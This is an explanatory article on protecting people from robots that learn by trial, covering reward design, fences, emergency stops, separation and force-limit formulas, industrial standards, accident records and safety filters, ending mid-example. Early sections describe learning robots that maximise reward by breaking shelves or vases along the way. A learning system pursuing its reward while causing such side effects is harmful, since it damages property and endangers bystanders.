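# Barriers, Emergency Stops and Learned Safety for Robots That Learn

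## How robots learn by trial and what can go wrong

A robot learns by trial when a computer tries movements, measures how well each one did the job, and shifts toward those that worked well. Engineers use this method for skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking on uneven ground or handling soft objects. But the robot must sometimes make a movement whose result nobody has seen yet, and a bad one can injure a person or wreck the machine.

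Few robots work this way so far. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that most robots in use are factory machines that repeat a single task. There are around 5 million of these machines. The essay also cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people) will ship in 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024. Many of these humanoids will work in places that can't be fenced off. Engineers disagree about what should protect people from a learning robot in such places: physical barriers and stop buttons, a calculated check on every movement, or safe behavior that the robot learns along with its job.

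### Learning to move a box

Suppose a robot arm has to move boxes from a conveyor belt to a shelf. Many times a second, its computer reads the camera and the joint angles and sends a command to the motors. The rule that turns those readings into the next action is called the *policy*. In a learning robot, the policy is often a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, and the robot learns by adjusting them.

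The designer also supplies a *reward*, a number that the computer works out after each action: say 1 when a box lands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* is the search, by trial, for the policy that collects the most reward. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial for control engineers, write the quantity to maximise as an expected sum, which comes to

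E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The sum has no separate term for danger. If the designer has set no penalty for breaking a shelf, a policy that breaks the shelf and delivers the box still earns the full reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many other things that a robot can break.

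Rewards on real robots can be just as simple. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged, 1.2 kg robot built for researchers with little hardware experience. Its reward at each time step is the distance it has moved in the desired direction since the previous one. With only this reward, the robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour.

A robot that only repeats the best action it has found so far will never find a better one, so it has to *explore* by trying actions that currently look worse. The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. One of the two learning methods on the Open Ant used an ε of 0.255. The program made two decisions a second, so it picked a random action about every two seconds. Optimistic exploration methods rate untried actions as if they would turn out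 well, which steers the robot toward them.

Amodei and colleagues observe that neither recipe tries to avoid dangerous situations. A random choice can swing the box arm into the shelf as easily as over the belt. Optimism may be worse, because it scores every untried action as promising, including those that any person would have ruled out. The reward can correct the error only after the arm has made it, and only if a sensor registers the damage. Amodei and colleagues also warn that exploration that follows one consistent plan for a while could do even more harm. Random jerks partly cancel out, but a consistent plan can move the arm all the way into the shelf.

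Engineers use the term *safe exploration* for trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without causing unacceptable harm during the learning.

### During training, in use, and when learning goes on

Exploration does the least damage in simulation, where the arm can smash a virtual shelf a million times. But simulators get details wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the roboticist Puze Liu describes an arm that learned to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. The policy scored on 86% of attempts in simulation but 12% on the real arm. Raising that to 71% took about 24 hours and 3,000 attempts of further learning on the real table. The gap can be smaller. When Lupu and colleagues moved ten simulated walking policies onto the Open Ant, all ten walked in the right direction, although the best one in simulation ranked only sixth on the real robot. Still, for many jobs some of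 the trial and error has to happen on hardware. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that, for robot hands, each mistake on hardware uses up robot time, resets and attention to the machine.

Once the policy is good enough, the engineers can freeze it. A frozen policy no longer explores, which removes one source of danger, but the robot may still meet conditions that its training did not contain, a difference that engineers call *distribution shift*. Amodei and colleagues stress that a learned system can be wrong in such conditions while remaining highly confident. Mistakes also add up with repetition. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

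A robot can also cause harm when its policy makes no mistake. In June 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported the engineers' statement that the robot had been working "as intended". The robot was giving a martial-arts show in China, and *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) described the kick as an accident that ended well. If the engineers are right, retraining the robot to kick more accurately would not have prevented the accident, because the problem was that a child stood within its reach.

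Some robots keep learning after delivery, which combines both dangers. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots pooled their successes, failures and occasional human corrections, and the system periodically sent them an updated policy. Average success reached 95%. The argument for continued learning is that conditions in real use keep changing, so a policy that stops learning falls behind. But continued learning makes safety harder to establish, because a test before delivery covers only the policy the robot had at the time. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, machines on the same task may simultaneously run different versions of the policy.

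The phrase "safe reinforcement learning" covers two separate requirements, safety during training and safety after it, which Liu writes as two formulas. Let k be a number that depends on the robot's situation and its action, say 1 when the box arm hits something and 0 otherwise. Safe exploration requires k ≤ 0 at every step, starting with the first. The other requirement, which Liu calls safe policy learning, is only that by the end of training the expected total of k (with later steps counting for less, as in the reward) stays below some limit η. If η is 0.1, a finished policy that hits something once in ten runs would pass, no matter how many collisions happened during training.

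Liu says that engineers must know a great deal beforehand to meet the stricter demand: the limits the robot has to respect, how it moves, or a backup policy that can rescue it. Liu judges that this does not scale to complex systems. The robots that people understand least are therefore also the hardest to train safely on real hardware. The weaker demand requires less knowledge and is easier to carry over from one task to another, but the result is sensitive to distribution shift.

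### People, property and the robot itself

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 recorded accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which work with robots injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturing's share is high mostly because the sector used 89% of the country's industrial robots. The figures cover industrial robots in general, so they don't give an injury rate for robots that learn, but they do show that a factory setting alone does not prevent injuries.

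Statistics seldom include property damage, but it may decide whether anyone wants a robot at home. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that the remaining difficulty is stopping robots from crushing the glassware.

People who train physical robots routinely see them get damaged. During development the Open Ant wore down its feet, cracked its leg housings and fractured a hip cover. A leg broke during a learning run, possibly because a screw was missing, and the experimenters repaired it within ten minutes. For their second learning method, Lupu and colleagues cut the initial phase of purely random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the robot. Bigger robots cost more to repair. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported that a new humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree lost part of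 a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in October 2026.

It matters which of these harms an experiment measured, because damage to a robot can be acceptable during learning but injury to a person is not. Yet much of the research on safe learning counts falls and collisions of the robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, presents a method that reduces falls while a four-legged robot learns to walk. All its experiments ran in simulation, with no bystanders, so the results are evidence about damage to the robot and only indirectly about harm to people.

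### The same job in a cell and in a home

Two imaginary robots will serve as test cases for the arguments that follow. The first is the box-moving arm, which learns inside a fenced factory cell. The second is a walking robot that learns to carry boxes from the front door of a home to a cupboard.

| | Arm in a fenced cell | Walking robot in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Access by people | Nobody inside the fence while the arm is running | Residents, guests and children within reach at any hour |
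| Balance | Bolted to the floor | Has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright |
| Objects | One belt, one shelf, a few sizes of box | Boxes of every kind, among stairs, pets, toys and glass |
| Supervision | A trained operator outside the fence, with a stop button | A resident, an operator far away, or nobody |

The cell is a physical version of what Amodei and colleagues call bounded exploration, in which the robot can try any action within a region where even the worst one does only limited harm. This can also help the robot learn. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that when an arm was in a highly uncertain situation, letting it explore within safety boundaries often worked better than frequent human guidance.

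Actions that are harmless for a robot on a fixed base can make a walking robot fall. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, explain that exploratory movements easily unbalance a humanoid, so laboratories usually hang it from a fixed frame, which limits where it can go and what it can learn. The team replaced the frame with a robot arm that held a small humanoid (56 cm tall, 3.4 kg) by four elastic ropes, gave way when it stepped sideways and lifted it when it tipped over. Twenty minutes of real practice doubled its walking speed. Industrial arms can lift as much as 600 kg, so the approach could extend to full-size humanoids, but only in a laboratory. Balance also affects how a robot should react to people. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes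 round the corner, which an arm on a pedestal would not need to do.

Supervision is weak in both factories and homes, though for different reasons. A person can keep a learning robot safe by watching it and taking over in time, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) notes that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long this can go on and for how many robots. Factories can pay supervisors to work in shifts, but supervision in homes raises doubts about privacy. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports such doubts about the 1X NEO, a humanoid due in American homes at the end of 2026 that will at first depend on human operators to steer it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

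### Where the protection sits

The robot's policy sends a command to the motors, which produce a movement in a room. Engineers can place protection at any point along that path, and each of the three positions in the dispute corresponds to a different point.

One approach is to put the protection outside the policy. A *safeguard* is a physical or hard-wired device, such as a fence or a switch that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate. An *emergency stop* is a command, usually from a button, that overrides everything else and stops the robot. These devices work the same way whatever the policy has learned. However, Amodei and colleagues doubted in 2016 that designers of complex systems could hard-code a protection against every failure.

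A second option is to place a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to danger. Some designs hand control to a *fallback controller*, a separate program that brings the robot to a *safe state*, one in which it can remain without endangering anyone.

The third position makes safety part of what the robot learns. The designer may add penalties to the reward. *SLAC* (2025), for example, penalises large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force while the robot practises in simulation. Alternatively, the robot may learn a *safety critic*, a function that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) objects that safety from training holds in general but does not ensure that the robot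 respects its limits in every situation. That paper has a reason to favour this view because it proposes a filter, but the objection follows directly from Liu's second formula, which sets a limit on an average.

In practice, engineers combine the layers, and hardly anyone proposes training a powerful robot without a stop button. The arm in *UniIntervene++* (2026) has fixed limits on its actions and a learned program that decides when to step in and correct the policy, and a person can override both by hand. *SafeExplorer* states that its learning method does not replace emergency stops, hardware safeguards or human supervision.

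The disagreement is over which layer must guarantee safety if the others fail. In the factory cell, the fence can do so however badly the learned policy behaves, provided that it can withstand the arm at full reach and full speed. If the factory takes the fence down so that people can work beside the arm, and relies on a filter to slow the arm whenever someone is near, an error in the filter can break someone's wrist. The home has no fence, so either the filter or the learned policy must guarantee safety there, unless the manufacturer makes the robot so light and weak that its worst movement does little harm. Such a robot may not be able to lift the box.

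## The case for barriers and emergency stops

The fence around the box-moving arm has to withstand the arm at full reach and full speed. An engineer can calculate both figures from the arm's length, weight and motors before the robot has learned anything, and they don't change when the policy does. This is the main argument for safeguards. A strong enough fence works as well against an odd strategy the arm discovers in its sixth week as against its random movements in the first hour, so the arm can explore freely inside it.

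The case for barriers and emergency stops depends on three conditions. People must stay out of the robot's space, or a sensor must detect them early enough. The robot's reach, including anything it might drop or throw, must have a known limit. Stopping the robot must also end the danger. If any of these conditions fails, a safeguard can work exactly as designed and still not protect people.

Learning makes it harder to judge a robot's reach by watching it. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, defines several spaces around an industrial arm. The maximum space is everything the arm and its gripper could reach. Limits on the joints reduce this to the restricted space, and the job uses only part of that, the operating space. Because learning changes the operating space, a box-moving arm that has kept to the belt and the shelf for a month may swing wide to the left tomorrow.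 Its fence therefore has to enclose the whole restricted space, and the devices that limit the joints have to work independently of the policy.

### Fences, gates and light curtains

A fence keeps people out, but somebody has to go in to clear a jam or pick up a fallen box. The fence therefore usually has an *interlocked gate*, with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. The robot should then stay still until a person outside has checked that the cell is empty and pressed a reset button.

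Robots do not have to be fenced in. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that a robot cell is any arrangement with safeguards that protect people from the robot, and that laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide this protection. Nelson Shea led the working group behind the international standard for industrial robots and works for Universal Robots, which sells robot arms for use beside people.

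A *light curtain* is a row of parallel beams across an opening. When a person breaks a beam, the robot stops. The curtain holds nobody back, so it has to stand far enough from the arm that the arm is still by the time the person gets there. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, gives the formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

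K is the approach speed, which the standard fixes at 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time the system needs to stop. C allows for how far a hand can get between the beams before it breaks one. It equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a curtain with d = 30 and a robot that stops in 0.4 s, the distance for a reaching hand is 2,000 × 0.4 + 128 = 928 mm.

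The formula assumes that the hazard stays in place, as an arm on a pedestal does. A humanoid can walk toward the curtain, so its speed adds to the person's. T is a bigger problem because, according to the study, a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride. The case for safeguards rests on their independence from the policy, but here the calculated distance depends on it, and somebody would have to measure the stopping time again after an update. The study restricted the robot's route and speed and used the longest stopping time measured, but it does not call the result a certified distance.

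### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines them for users of its arms, and the company also lists how it uses each one.

| Category | What happens | Use on these arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | The robot brakes under control, then power goes off | Emergency stop |
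| 2 | The robot brakes under control and power stays on | Protective stop, for example when someone enters the area |

Each stop category has a drawback. A category 0 stop does not rely on the motors or the control software, so it is the natural choice when either may be faulty, but nothing steers the arm while it comes to rest. Category 1 uses the motors to brake, so they have to work for a fraction of a second longer. Category 2 lets the arm resume its job as soon as the person has left, but the motors still have power, and a fault could move the arm while somebody's hand is in the gripper. Engineers therefore add a *monitored standstill*, a separate function that checks that the arm is still.

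Cutting the power does not always remove the danger. A walking robot may fall over, and a raised arm can sink under its own weight. The 2025 edition of the robot standard therefore requires the arm to hold a safe position when power fails, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the old and new editions.

A gate switch, scanner or light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically. An emergency stop usually needs a person who notices the danger, knows where the button is and reaches it in time. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide for machine builders, reports that the 2025 standard makes both kinds of stop mandatory but sets a lower default level of reliability for the emergency stop. The standard also requires a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift,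 partly because workers had been using the emergency stop for this purpose.

### How much floor a moving robot needs

Where a person and a robot share a floor without a fixed boundary, both of them move. Engineers then use a sensor that keeps measuring the distance between them, a method called *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot has to slow down or stop before the distance falls below a minimum, S_p. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as a sum:

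S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks toward the box arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate, stopping after another 0.3 s.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
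| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor registers it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Possible error in the measured positions of the person (Z_d) and the robot (Z_r) | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Minimum distance | Sum | 1.19 m |

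The person's walking makes up more than half of the total. A faster robot increases this term too, because it takes longer to brake and the person keeps walking until it stops. The table below is for a robot whose brakes stay the same, so that braking time grows in proportion to speed. The last column gives the area of a circle around an arm with a reach of 1 m.

| Robot speed | Braking time | S_p | Floor needed |
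|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.61 m | 8 m² |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.79 m | 10 m² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.19 m | 15 m² |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.22 m | 33 m² |

Few homes can spare 33 m² around a robot, and a factory pays rent on every metre. An alternative is to vary the speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the same relation for the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance S:

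v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − a·T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is the reaction time, and C covers all uncertainty about positions. With the figures from the example (a = 3.33 m/s² and C = 0.30 m), the arm may move at up to 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.19 m away and up to 0.52 m/s when the person is 0.80 m away. At 0.46 m, it must be stationary.

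The same formula shows why engineers don't rely on the emergency button as the main protection. If the robot stops only after a supervisor notices the danger and presses the button, the reaction time might be 1 s instead of 0.1 s. The minimum distance in the example then rises from 1.19 m to 3.53 m, even with an alert supervisor whose hand is near the button.

The calculated minimum distance is only as reliable as the figures used. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed that a person in its small workspace would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, which gave a minimum of 0.35 m for a slow robot (0.3 m/s). If the person approaches at the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m. The figures also change as the robot is used. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which the minimum is 1.90 m before allowing for worse conditions. Heat, the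 load in the gripper, the floor surface, wear and dirt on the sensors all affect braking or detection. Once the calculation allows for worse conditions, a person standing 2.0 m away is about 0.86 m too close.

None of these changes comes from the policy, so they affect a robot with a fixed program just as much. But the policy sets the robot's speed, and a distance calculated for 1 m/s is too short if the policy can command 2 m/s. The speed limit therefore needs a monitor outside the policy.

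### Limits on force

Some jobs require people and robots to touch, or to share a space too small for useful separation. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. According to IBF Solutions, the standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a *quasi-static* contact, the robot clamps a body part that can't get away, such as a hand against a table. In a *transient* contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move back. The standard limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces.

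Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* gives the result:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the highest permitted force, k the stiffness of the contact, m_r the moving mass of the robot and m_h the mass of the body part. With round numbers for illustration (100 N, 50,000 N/m, a 10 kg arm and a 1 kg hand), the arm may move at up to 0.47 m/s. Padding that halves the stiffness raises this limit to 0.66 m/s. Cutting the arm's moving mass to 1 kg instead raises it to 0.63 m/s.

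A force limit is probably the most useful safeguard for robots outside a cell, because it goes wherever the robot goes. It also holds for any policy, as long as separate electronics enforce it. But the policy still controls what the robot holds and how. A push that is harmless from a padded palm can cut someone if the robot is holding a broken glass. Similarly, OSHA says that in factories, even arms that carry only 3 kg and look harmless can have very dangerous uses.

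The 2025 standard sets lower reliability requirements for the safety functions of robots in *Class I*, its category for very weak robots. Hartmann and colleagues give the limits for this class as an arm weighing at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. A force of 50 N is about the weight of a 5 kg object, so such an arm could put away light parcels but not a case of wine.

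### What the 2025 standard covers

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers of robots, and Part 2 is for the firms that build them into a workplace. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced the 2011 edition in 2025. IBF Solutions reports that the new version became a harmonised standard in the European Union on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows it, the authorities presume that the robot meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

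Much of the revision spells out what the old edition left to careful readers. According to Nelson Shea, the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20. Hartmann and colleagues list several that bear directly on the conditions for a good safeguard:

- monitored standstill
- monitoring of speed limits
- limits on stopping time and stopping distance
- an interlock that prevents an unexpected start or restart
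- limits in software on the space the arm may enter

A manufacturer that provides all of these has fixed most of the values in the separation formula without relying on the policy. Designers must now also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include workers climbing over barriers.

The standard also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application and its risk assessment, not only on the robot. The same arm may be safe with a sponge and unsafe with a blade. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the American version, R15.06-2025, makes the same change. This principle is awkward for a robot that learns new jobs. If each new object or tool makes a new application, somebody has to repeat the risk assessment every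 time, or the original assessment has to cover everything the robot might learn to do.

The walking robot that carries boxes to a cupboard falls outside the standard. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and any place to which the public or "non-working adults" have access. It also excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm sits on a mobile platform, so even in a factory the standard would cover a humanoid's arms but not its walking. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers can still apply the principles to other kinds of robot. Force limits and stop functions do transfer, but the separation formula transfers much less well, because a toddler or a cat in a narrow hallway would often come closer to the robot than the formula allows.

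### Learning in a restricted space

Google's experiments with robot arms are an early example of large-scale learning under physical limits. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 arms try to pick objects out of bins over two months. The arms made about 800,000 attempts, roughly half of them with random movements, which succeeded 10–30% of the time. In a later test with unfamiliar objects, the trained system failed on 20 of 100 attempts, compared with 69 for random grasping.

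The safeguards were modest. The arms were light, the two-finger grippers gave way under load, and the robots stood in a controlled laboratory. The experimenters moved each arm by hand to the corners of its workspace and stored the positions, and the program discarded any movement that would have ended outside them. During the two months, the team updated the network four times and lengthened each attempt from two steps to as many as ten. The stored corners did not depend on the network, so the team had no reason to change them when it updated the network. Supporters of safeguards claim this advantage, although the experiment studied grasping and did not test the safeguards.

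Google's researchers used similar limits when two robot arms learned to open a door from scratch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) describes a maximum speed and strict position limits for each joint, and an imaginary sphere that the hand had to stay within. If a command would have taken the hand outside the sphere, the program redirected it along the surface and slightly back toward the centre. The researchers found these limits sufficient for tasks without contact, but they had to add further rules for tasks with contact, since a hand that stays inside the sphere can still wrench a door handle.

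A restricted space also limits what the robot learns. Levine and colleagues warn that their robot arms practised only on flat surfaces, so the system would probably do badly on shelves or in narrow compartments. They add that the best training data would come from robots at work in the real world. This is a serious drawback for a home robot. It can practise indefinitely in a padded laboratory, but the laboratory won't contain its future owner's staircase, so it will first attempt that staircase without padding.

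### What the deaths and injuries show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and found 41 deaths. In 34 of them (83%), the robot was of a kind that stays in one place. In 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description specified the task, the victim was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

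These figures suggest that fences work until somebody has to go inside. In the cases that Layne's institute had investigated, the victims came into contact with robots that still had power. Layne advises enforcing the guarded area around traditional industrial robots, and shutting off and locking the power before any work that isn't routine.

Less severe accidents also support the case for safeguards. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed with OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. A scanner that detects a walking adult may miss a hand, and the study recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs.

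Learning could make the problem of people entering the enclosure worse. A robot that is still learning drops more things and jams more often, and each mishap is a reason to open the gate. The robot arms used by Levine and colleagues ran without supervision, but people still had to change the objects in the bins.

Some workers enter a robot's working area without permission. On 21 July 1984 a worker at a die-casting plant in Michigan did so, probably by climbing over, under or around a safety rail. The rail ran along two sides of the area and had an interlocked gate, but the interlock worked only if someone opened the gate. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) reports that he was found with his chest trapped between the back of the robot and a steel pole. The robot had stalled but kept pressing on him, and he died five days later. He was 34, had 15 years' experience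 in die casting and had completed a week of robot training about a month before the accident. Colleagues had seen him inside the area before and warned him.

The pole was a safeguard meant to restrict the arm's movement, but it created the gap that trapped him. The robot had stopped, but that did not help him because a stalled motor can keep pushing. The CDC, the US public health agency, judged that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. The company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence.

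A fence would have been better than a rail, but people climb fences too. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, in 1981. Opening the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the fence and the robot's arm crushed him. His colleagues could not stop the robot in time because they did not know how to switch it off.

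The CDC report cites two surveys of non-fatal robot injuries in which unauthorised entry accounted for only 11.2% of cases in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share of injuries occurred during the necessary work of programming or repairing the robot.

Even the basic facts took time to establish. In 1985 the CDC called the Michigan death the first documented robot fatality in the United States, based on information available to its workplace-safety institute, NIOSH. Layne, who works at NIOSH, dates the first such death to 1979. Posch identifies the victim as Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack at a Ford factory to fetch parts by hand. No one found him for about half an hour. Layne also thinks the total of 41 is too low, because a keyword search misses any accident whose description doesn't contain the right word.

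A more complete count of deaths would still not give the risk, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. These figures don't establish that robots became several times safer, because the deaths are only American and a robot that runs all year behind a locked gate adds little to the time people spend near robots.

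The share of stationary robots has the same weakness. If workers spent 95% of their hours around robots with stationary ones, the seven deaths with mobile robots would make an hour near a mobile robot almost four times as deadly as an hour near a stationary one. If they spent 70% of those hours with stationary robots, an hour near a mobile robot would be only about half as deadly. The records do not show which figure is closer to the truth. They also do not count the accidents that fences and gates prevented and, like the Korean figures, do not distinguish robots that learn from other robots.

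## The case for a calculated check on every action

A fence protects one place, and a walking robot can leave it. Control theorists, who study the mathematics of steering machines, propose a barrier that travels with the robot, a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The policy may then learn anything, because the filter checks each proposed action with a *model*, a set of equations that predict how the robot's position and speed will change.

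Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain the appeal of this division of labour in *The Safety Filter*, a review of these methods. Engineers can design the filter without knowing which job the robot will learn, and the learning method can ignore danger because the robot effectively can't crash. They also prove that an ideal filter, which blocks only the actions that would make it possible to force a later failure, reduces the robot's performance no more than safety itself requires. Such a filter works for any policy, as a fence does, but it depends on a prediction, which a fence does not.

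### When it is too late to brake

A filter that blocked only the actions that cause an immediate collision would usually act too late, because the robot would already be moving too fast to stop. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of the field is that actions that break no rule now can still make disaster unavoidable later. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

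Control theorists describe such situations in terms of *states*. A state is a list of numbers, such as distance and speed, that is enough to predict what the robot can do next. The *constraint set* contains every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The *safe set* contains only states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. The drone is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set.

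The filter is meant to keep the robot inside a safe set. If the robot starts there and each action keeps it there, it never fails. Some safe sets are easy to find. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot that stands still and touches nothing is safe forever, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers might be dissatisfied with it. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for the robot to do its job.

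### Reachability

The most thorough method, *reachability analysis*, computes the largest safe set there is. It assigns a number V to every state by means of a recursion:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

Here x is the current state, u is an action, and f(x, u) is the next state according to the model. The margin l(x) measures how far the robot is from failure now, for example its distance from a wall, and becomes negative when the robot fails. V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it chooses the best actions from now on. The maximum is taken over the available actions, and the minimum keeps the smallest margin over time. The safe set is all states where V(x) is at least 0.

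For example, suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall, moving toward it at 3 m per step, and can change its speed by 1 m per step at each step. The computer first sets V to the current margin, 2. When it looks one step ahead, the best action is to slow to 2 m per step, which brings the robot right up to the wall, so V drops to 0. Two steps ahead, the robot has slowed to 1 m per step and ends up 1 m past the wall, so V drops to −1 and stays there. The robot was therefore already unable to stop in time when it was 2 m from the wall. If it had started 3 m away, V would have been exactly 0, because full braking would just have been enough.

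With V in a table, the filter looks up the state that the proposed action would produce. If V is at least 0 there, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it applies the action with the highest V. Hsu and colleagues add an imaginary opponent to the recursion. For every action, the opponent chooses the worst disturbance within a fixed limit, such as a gust of wind or the effect of a worn motor. A state counts as safe only if the robot can avoid failure despite these disturbances.

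This kind of filter does nothing until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, and then it takes over completely. If the policy keeps pushing toward the edge, control switches back and forth between the policy and the filter, which makes the robot jerk.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* gives a smoother response by restricting the robot before it gets to the edge. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and 0 on its edge. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

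dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h would change under the action. The number γ, measured per second, sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. The condition lets h fall quickly far from danger, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge. Even if the robot always uses up its margin as fast as the condition allows, h shrinks like e^(−γt) and never reaches 0.

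*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set if h is not falling anywhere on the boundary. The modern condition applies throughout the set, so it can slow the robot gradually. If a small error, such as noise, pushes the robot slightly past the boundary, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to rise and the robot to return.

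The filter picks the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one the policy proposed. For many robots, this is an optimisation problem small enough to solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on two driving tasks, keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and staying in lane, with limits on how hard the car could brake and steer.

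### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot is d = 1 m from a wall, moves toward it at v = 1.5 m/s and can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². A suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

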